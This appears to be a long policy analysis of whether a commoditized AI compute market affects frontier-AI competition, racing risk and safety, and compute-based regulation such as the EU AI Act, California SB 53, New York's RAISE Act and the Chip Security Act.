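A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and answering each question afterwards costs little. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that a market like this tends towards natural monopoly. As Goldstein and Salib summarise the argument, the leading developers raise money for training runs that rivals can't afford, sell the models cheaply, collect data from their many users, and use that data to train better models.

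Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found fierce competition in November 2024. Sixteen laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4 in the 20 months since its release. In side-by-side tests, users would be expected to prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a top-three model within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

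But Korinek and Vipra also saw a growing tendency towards natural monopoly. Spending on the largest training runs was roughly tripling every year, so a market of any given size could support fewer developers over time. They could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs contributed to these deals.

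Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They describe a developer that spends $1 billion on a training run and about $5 billion on answering users, and takes in more than $10 billion. On those figures, two developers sharing the customers would together spend $7 billion, 17% more than the $6 billion one developer would spend.

OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests a higher figure. Epoch AI reports that the company spent about $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, and estimates that it split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, so counting only the final training run leaves out most of the fixed cost. If OpenAI spent $8 billion on each, splitting its customers evenly with a second developer that did the same research would raise total spending from $16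 billion to $24 billion, or by 50%. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, most of it on research and training, and had revenue of only $4.5 billion.

The premise that fixed costs are small has therefore not held up well. But developers choose how much research to do, and they do some of it only because their rivals do, so the 50% is partly a result of the race. The market has also grown fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

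Narechania and Sitaraman's argument from user data looks weaker. Developers now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Goldstein and Salib argue that good problems matter much more for this than large numbers of users. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement, and worry more about a laboratory using its best model to speed up its own research, which would let the leader pull further ahead with each generation. A strong effect of this kind should leave followers far behind, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, as not too far behind in quality.

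Goldstein and Salib also object that most of the opposing studies are out of date. They count RAND's 2024 test, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, among the studies published before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap models and before reinforcement learning became so important. The objection is fair for the claims about data but weaker for the claims about cost, because spending on research has risen sharply since then.

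### The price of being six months late

Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that a follower can match the best model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They reason that better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, and that performance rises so slowly with compute that a slightly worse model needs far less of it.

Their main example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million covers only the final training run. V3 also came out about 21 months after GPT-4, so the six-month delay and the low cost come from different comparisons.

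Two trends suggest roughly how much compute a six-month delay would save. Korinek and Vipra estimate that the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. The run that produced the best model six months ago would therefore have used about half as much compute as today's, and better methods would now achieve the same result with about 60% of that amount. The table assumes that both trends continue and that the leader's latest run occupies 100,000 accelerators for three months.

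| How far behind the follower is | Compute needed, as a share of the leader's latest run | Accelerators needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 29,000 |
| 12 months | 9% | 8,600 |
| 24 months | 0.7% | 740 |

Following closely is still expensive. A follower one year behind the leader could train on a mid-sized neocloud's machines, and a follower two years behind could choose among a large share of the roughly 200 neoclouds. Commoditized compute therefore helps followers much more than it helps challengers for the lead. The savings also depend on followers learning the better methods, and Korinek and Vipra note that the leading laboratories publish much less about their models than they did before ChatGPT.

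### How much compute could newcomers rent?

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025. The last column shows the cost of renting that much for a year at $2.80 per H100-hour, close to the public price in mid-2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | A year's rent at $2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
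| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | $43 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | $39 billion |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | $29 billion |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | $24 billion |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | $15 billion |

Large customers pay less than the public prices used in the last column, but a newcomer that wanted only as much compute as the smallest of the five would still need roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

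The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Everyone else therefore had 6 to 10 million, enough for nine to sixteen developers the size of SpaceX's AI division. Other users already had most of that compute, and much of it is in clusters too small for a frontier run. Newcomers would have to outbid those users, and the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

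The share of compute left for other developers may also shrink. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't forecast this, because sustaining that growth would soon take more money than the economy could easily supply.

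The main obstacle for a would-be frontier developer is money rather than a lack of compute providers. This fits the history of xAI, which rented compute from Oracle in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and reached the top three that year. A more competitive cloud market would probably lead to many more developers six months to two years behind the leaders, and perhaps one or two more at the front.

### Racing to the precipice

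How extra developers affect safety depends on how developers respond to one another. The standard starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

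The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind which team succeeds.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That point rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it lets a reckless team overtake almost any other if they range from 0 to 1.

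In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all choose the same safety level. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. In return it accepts an extra 0.01 chance of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when

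s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5. The more rivals a team has, the less often its own precautions decide the outcome, so the less it loses by cutting them.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by D points and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth at most s − D. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is how much less a team values a rival's safe win than its own. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability.

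The table applies the formulas with e equal to 1.

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster with 2 teams | With 3 teams | With 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 4 | 8% | 11% | 33% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

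The danger is highest when skill matters little. Extra teams increase it in every row except the one where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

These percentages show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose their precautions once, that only the first AI matters, that capabilities are independent of one another, and that disaster depends only on the winner. The teams cannot make agreements and face no regulator. Compute doesn't appear in the model, so any conclusion about the cloud depends on how compute changes n, μ, e and what teams know.

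### What the cloud changes in the race

Commoditized compute would bring in more developers, but most would not add to n, the number of competing developers, because a developer two years behind isn't competing to build the first powerful AI. Commoditization could also lower μ. If every serious developer can rent the same chips on the same terms, developers differ less in capability, and a reckless one gains more by skipping tests. In every version of the model, a lower μ means more danger. The effect would be small if talent and methods matter much more than hardware, and nobody has measured how much more they matter.

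Concentrated compute could still support many developers, since three hyperscalers could rent to fifty. But large providers tend to reserve capacity for the few customers who can sign very long contracts.

Concentration may also reduce enmity, because a firm minds a rival's success less when it profits from it. SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also collects rent from it, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. In the simplest version of the model, with three teams and μ equal to 1, cutting enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%. That benefit would disappear if SpaceX ended the lease to use the chips itself.

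A provider that races against its own customers also knows roughly how much compute they use. In the simplest model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because teams always run the least risk when they know nothing about capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a model in which two firms watch each other continuously. Each can race or pause at any moment, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold that rises steadily with research. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

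The two models disagree because they treat timing differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much caution to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's model lets firms respond to a breach by racing, provided they can see it. This seems more realistic, since real developers make decisions over years and respond to one another. It also supports the case for a cloud in which a few providers hold most of the usage records.

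### Do close followers speed up the leader?

Commoditized compute would bring followers closer to the leading developers, and economists disagree about how that would affect the leaders. Goldstein and Salib think it encourages leaders to move quickly, because they can charge high prices only until followers catch up and so have to keep producing something new. They warn that this works only up to a point, because a firm that can't profit from a new model at all has no reason to build one.

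*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats the reward for arriving first as the main reason to hurry, so a smaller reward slows every laboratory. Each laboratory in the model chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Going faster brings the rewards sooner and improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger it creates.

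| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, speed counting half as much towards the prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three laboratories under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

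The starting figures of 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at that speed. What can be learned from the table is how the effects compare. Gan's formula for how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly speed affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three laboratories the result is 8.3% a month. With κ cut in half, it is about 7.8% for six laboratories, allowing for the prize's smaller share of a larger industry. Six laboratories whose lead soon evaporates would therefore race slightly less hard than three whose lead lasts.

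That is the best argument that commoditized compute would slow the race, but its formula assumes that a newcomer brings its own full supply of compute and that total danger at a given pace doesn't rise with the number of laboratories. If each laboratory adds its own danger, the total rises with their number in the cases Gan calculated. Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that when rivals divide a fixed pool of resources, fragmentation leads them to put more of it towards speed.

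Extreme versions of the two views depend on whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes everything and the chance of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way. That chance therefore doesn't affect the choice between waiting and deploying, and players race however terrible the catastrophe would be. These assumptions fit a crowded field better than a small one, because each developer's restraint makes less difference when many others carry on.

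Fudenberg and Koh find that when two firms compete, fear of disaster can hold both back. The firms race if the risk is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier because it shortens the wait.

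*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar middle range. Against a careful rival, a careless player scores 121.6 points if it escapes disaster, while a careful one scores 59. Carelessness therefore gives the higher expected score until the risk of disaster exceeds about 51%. But once both players are careless, neither gains by becoming careful alone until the risk exceeds about 92%. An agreement could do a lot of good between those two figures, because each player would stay careful if it expected the other to.

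### What developers have done about pausing

Developers have had several chances to show restraint while compute was concentrated. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than the same rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Anthropic's decision fits that result, although we can't tell from one company's choice which pressures on it mattered most.

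In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools such a slowdown would need. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

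On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before by going faster. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

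A small group of companies could produce public support and a signed document within weeks, which would have been harder with thirty. But the companies did not slow down, and concentration left each one's reasons for racing in place.

The signatories also included no Chinese developer, and several of the closest followers are Chinese. If the leaders stopped training for six months and the followers didn't, the gap that Goldstein and Salib describe would close. If methods kept improving at the same rate, matching the leaders' last model after a year's pause would take only about 35% of the compute the leaders had used. Surpassing that model would take more compute, and a follower whose business is copying might not try. But the leaders couldn't count on that, and commoditized compute would give them more followers to worry about.

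### Shortage, glut and the cost of stopping

Long contracts seem to make a pause harder, because a developer owes rent whether or not it trains anything. The effect is weaker during a shortage, when a developer that stops a training run can use the same chips to serve paying customers or sublet them. Moving 500,000 H100-equivalents out of research and renting them out at $2.80 an hour each would bring in about $12 billion a year. SpaceX has already rented an entire data centre to a rival.

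In a glut, the same developer would still owe rent on its spare chips but would have no customers for them, so it could use them only for research. Training another model would cost it little beyond its engineers' time, and a pause would save almost nothing. A developer with heavy rental commitments would therefore have more reason to keep racing, especially if it hoped a better model would bring back customers.

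Cheap compute would also lower the price of entry. At $1 an hour, renting as much compute as SpaceX's AI division used at the end of 2025 would cost about $5.4 billion a year instead of $15 billion. More companies and several governments could afford that. Followers would gain most, since a three-month run on 8,600 accelerators would cost about $19 million at that price.

The cause of the glut matters as much as the price, though. If chipmakers simply produced more than the industry could use, entrants would have cheap compute and willing investors, and the race would probably become more crowded. If customers wanted less AI than developers expected, the prize would shrink too, and investors would be less willing to pay for a newcomer's first model, however cheap the chips. In Gan's formula, halving the prize's share of what is at stake has the same effect as halving the importance of speed,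 which cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49% for three laboratories.

AI compute has not yet had a glut, in either a concentrated or a commoditized market. The 2026 shortage has kept marginal developers out and given any developer that pauses other uses for its chips. If supply overtakes demand, pauses will become harder to sustain in both kinds of market.

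## If cloud suppliers multiply, where can oversight of compute move?

Customer screening gets weaker as compute providers multiply, at least for smaller jobs, but governments can instead regulate the chips, the data centers that house them, or the companies that train the models. Legislators have gone furthest with developers, using training compute to decide which ones their laws cover.

### Laws that count operations

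The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate an unusually capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

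The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both set their compute thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards them. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York law shares most of California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (New York State Senate, 2026).

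| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
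| Enforcement begins | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

All these duties fall on the developer, so they don't depend on how many clouds exist. A developer that splits a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run between ten neoclouds must file the same reports as one that rents only from Amazon. The laws also cover companies such as Google DeepMind that train on their own chips.

### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost

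The size of a training run is

FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on the job. An H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at a realistic 35% utilisation it completes about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A 10<sup>26</sup> run therefore takes about 3.3 million chip-days, or 33,000 chips for 100 days. That is 79 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $160 million at $2 an hour.

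The table repeats the calculation for the lower thresholds, including 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Above that level, the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as "general-purpose", with lighter duties. The power figures assume 1,400 watts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment.

| Threshold | H100s for 100 days | Power | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent at $1 an hour |
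|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 33 | 46 kilowatts | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,300 | 4.6 megawatts | $16 million | $8 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 33,000 | 46 megawatts | $160 million | $80 million |

The number of buyers a lower price would add depends on how many organisations have budgets of each size. The number of companies above a given size roughly halves each time the size doubles. If AI training budgets follow the same pattern, cutting the price from $2 to $1 an hour would double the number of possible buyers, for example from 50 to 100. The increase would probably be smaller, because engineers' salaries wouldn't fall with the price of compute. Including the experiments before the final run, the compute bill could also be two to four times that of the final run alone, or $320 million to $640 million at $2 an hour.

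### Duties on developers

Cheaper compute would bring more developers under the same law, so regulators would need more staff. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). If 36 did, the unit would have one person per model.

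The EU can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers matter to any developer that wants European customers, wherever it rents its chips. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 1% of the rent for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a developer is more likely to worry about its reputation than about the fine.

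The state laws are weakest on the newcomers that commoditized compute would help most. Both states put their main duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but the main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers. Start-ups often raise money long before they reach $500 million in revenue, so one could train a model above the compute threshold while facing few duties and no fine under those clauses.

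Regulators must also be able to check a developer's figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the hardware, using the formula above, and the other starts from the model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token of training text. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore uses about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

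If the two methods give very different answers, the regulator knows that one of the developer's claims needs explaining. But the check works only on runs the developer has declared. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues look to whistleblowers and monitoring of large clusters. California protects safety staff who report violations, and its general whistleblower law covers other employees.

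California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Verification is harder in a market with many cloud providers, because an outsider would have to find all of a developer's providers before adding up the compute it bought from them.

### Chips that reveal where they are

Location verification puts the duty of oversight on chipmakers. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster. A chip moved from Singapore to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server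 in Singapore.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept timed messages, regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. A later text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to chips before their export or transfer abroad, so it would do little about chips already in use.

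The bill isn't yet law, but its chances have improved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In July Senator Banks's office named it as one of three chip bills likely to join the annual defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. These are almost certainly the three that Banks's office named. Scott had not publicly backed them before, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

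People with a stake in the bill disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not confirm this. In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) cites a demonstration on H100s. A demonstration suggests that the timing works, but doesn't show that it would work for millions of chips behind company firewalls or withstand owners tampering with the software.

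Location checks would still work well in a crowded cloud market, because a few American chip designers would build them into the chips. A server that times the chips' replies can check 200 providers almost as easily as five. The bill's other options are harder to scale, since 200 providers need many more audits than five, and a Malaysian neocloud couldn't use the certificates reserved for American companies. Location checks would be less useful if Huawei exported in large numbers, because nothing would require it to make chips that answer an American server.

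A location check also can't identify who is using a chip. A chip that stays in Malaysia and serves a barred Chinese company over the internet would pass every time. And the US government couldn't switch off a chip that failed the check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the law may not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The bill would help the US find smuggled chips and decide who gets the next shipment, but it wouldn't let the US interrupt a training run.

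### Watching the buildings

A site that draws 46 megawatts, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s in 100 days, needs outside approval for its grid connection and buildings. A government could grant those approvals on the condition that operators register large clusters and allow inspections. It could then check the number of chips on site against the number declared, and the chips' power use against the work the operator reports.

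The number of sites is manageable. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Even if owners had divided them all into clusters just big enough for a 10<sup>26</sup> run in 100 days, there would have been only 360 to 490 clusters worldwide. At $200,000 per inspection, visiting each one once a year would cost less than $100 million. For the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, the maximum number of clusters would be ten times higher, and inspectors would also have to consider many buildings that hold only ordinary servers. If the world's AI compute triples every year, the maximum number of clusters and the cost of inspecting them will triple too.

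The cluster-reporting duty in President Biden's revoked order began at about 100,000 H100s. A cluster a third that size could complete a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in 100 days without triggering that duty. The order covered this gap by also requiring the developer to report the run. Rules for sites and rules for developers work better together because each can reveal something the other misses.

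Site oversight would still work if cloud suppliers and chipmakers multiplied, because a data centre needs power whether it runs TPUs or Huawei chips. One inspection could cover many providers if they rented space in the same data centre. But an inspectorate can enter only the buildings in its own country. Satellite images can help with sites abroad, but they give only rough estimates. The top of Cottier and Bye's range for Huawei's Horinger campus was about four times the bottom, which is precise enough to find a large site but not to check a declaration.

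### More computing after training

Compute thresholds rest on the idea that a more capable model takes more compute to train. But developers now get a growing share of their gains in other ways. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra compute to work through each question, and some developers use one model to write training data for another. Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between a model's abilities and the compute used in pretraining, the initial training phase, has weakened.

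A law can respond by counting more kinds of computation. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters, with specific exceptions. California and New York already count reinforcement learning. But *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews several threshold regimes, finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference. It suggests that an ability that normally takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the system does far more computing for each answer.

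If so, the cost of renting chips for training would fall from $160 million to $1.6 million, while each answer would cost more. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and the system makes 1,000 attempts at each question, so that each final answer costs $10. Ten thousand answers would cost $100,000, but a billion would cost $10 billion. Heavy inference therefore suits people who need a few very good answers, and some of them may want to do harm. It also suits small providers, because small groups of chips can work on separate attempts without the fast network that frontier training needs. Thresholds don't cover this kind of work, even though it is where the rental market is closest to a commodity.

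Compute thresholds can also miss modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, renting that much compute would cost about $53 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The state laws cover only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, so a company that makes small changes to a large open-weight model appears to be exempt. These rules spare thousands of harmless businesses, but they also exempt anyone who can add a dangerous ability with little compute.

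### The same ability for less

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability. At Goldstein and Salib's rate, a halving every eight months, the compute needed for an ability that now takes slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall as follows.

| Months from now | Operations needed | Laws whose threshold it still passes | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
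| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | EU, California, New York | $160 million | $80 million |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | EU | $40 million | $20 million |
| 32 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | None | $10 million | $5 million |
| 48 | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | None | $2.5 million | $1.3 million |

Halving the rental price of compute once helps a newcomer as much as eight months of better methods. So over several years, a competitive cloud market would matter much less than progress in methods, which would continue even if three hyperscalers owned every chip.

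Figures for real models fit this rate. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4 and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek's V3, the better model. V3 used 6.4 times less compute, and a halving every eight months over the 21 months between them would give 6.2 times less. One pair of models can't prove a trend, but V3 was well below the EU's threshold. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, is estimated at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so it may not have been a "frontier model" under either state's law.

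Under the AI Act, the Commission has to update its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but whether it should raise or lower it depends on the purpose. A regulator that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering the threshold, while one that wants only the most advanced models has to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing. Erben and colleagues recommend covering only the most advanced models, with a threshold that picks out the top 10 to 20. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found in April that it had not committed to a change. The threshold still appears to be the same.

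### Training in several places

Barnett argues that a threshold protects people only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are safe. As training needs less compute, models below the threshold could become dangerous, and spreading training over several sites could remove the need for large clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates, from a simulation based on published experiments, that distributed runs could exceed proposed compute thresholds, though at a higher cost than training in one place.

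Splitting a training run across several sites would weaken site oversight most, because site oversight depends on a large run needing a large building. Location checks would still show where each chip was, but not that chips in different places were working on the same model. Developer duties would be least affected, because the law counts operations wherever they happen. An honest developer might use several sites because no single one had enough power, and it would report the total as usual.

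Barnett suggests several responses to developers that want to hide. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters or allow fewer chips in them, though they would then have to track many more owners. Internet providers could look for unusual data transfers, which a skilled operator might disguise, and intelligence agencies could search for hidden projects. A market with many small providers makes all these measures harder because there are more places to check and more firms that may not notice what a customer is doing. This is one of the few ways commoditization could weaken rules that don't rely on compute providers.

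### A first filter or a measure of danger?

Critics say that training compute measures the wrong thing. A small model that helps design a chemical weapon can be more dangerous than a large one that writes marketing copy. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that the AI Act began as a technology-neutral law about how companies use AI, and that legislators added compute thresholds only after large general-purpose models such as ChatGPT appeared. It considers a threshold based on a single measure a significant departure from that approach.

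A model's danger also depends on how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study in the Commission's series, proposes a way to measure this. Biased answers, for example, do more harm when a model has many users, so a small model with 100 million users could be more dangerous than a large one with a thousand.

Defenders mostly accept that compute is a crude proxy. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable measure for choosing which models deserve closer scrutiny. Erben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though the two studies are not fully independent, since Lennart Heim worked on both. Their strongest argument is that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold mostly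 spares small companies, and a compute provider can help check the figure without seeing trade secrets.

A threshold used as a filter can include some harmless models, because later tests can release them. Missing a dangerous model is much worse. In the EU, the Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone has to notice the model first, and the unit of 36 people is already busy with the large ones. Neither state law gives officials a similar power. California's department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may need another law when they do.

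## Should governments keep compute concentrated to make oversight easier?

State laws bind developers no matter how many cloud providers they rent from, but only the firm holding the chips can interrupt a training run. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer a cloud market with few firms. In January 2025 the US government tried to create such a market abroad by deciding which companies could install American chips there and how many they could install.

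### What a regulator gains and loses

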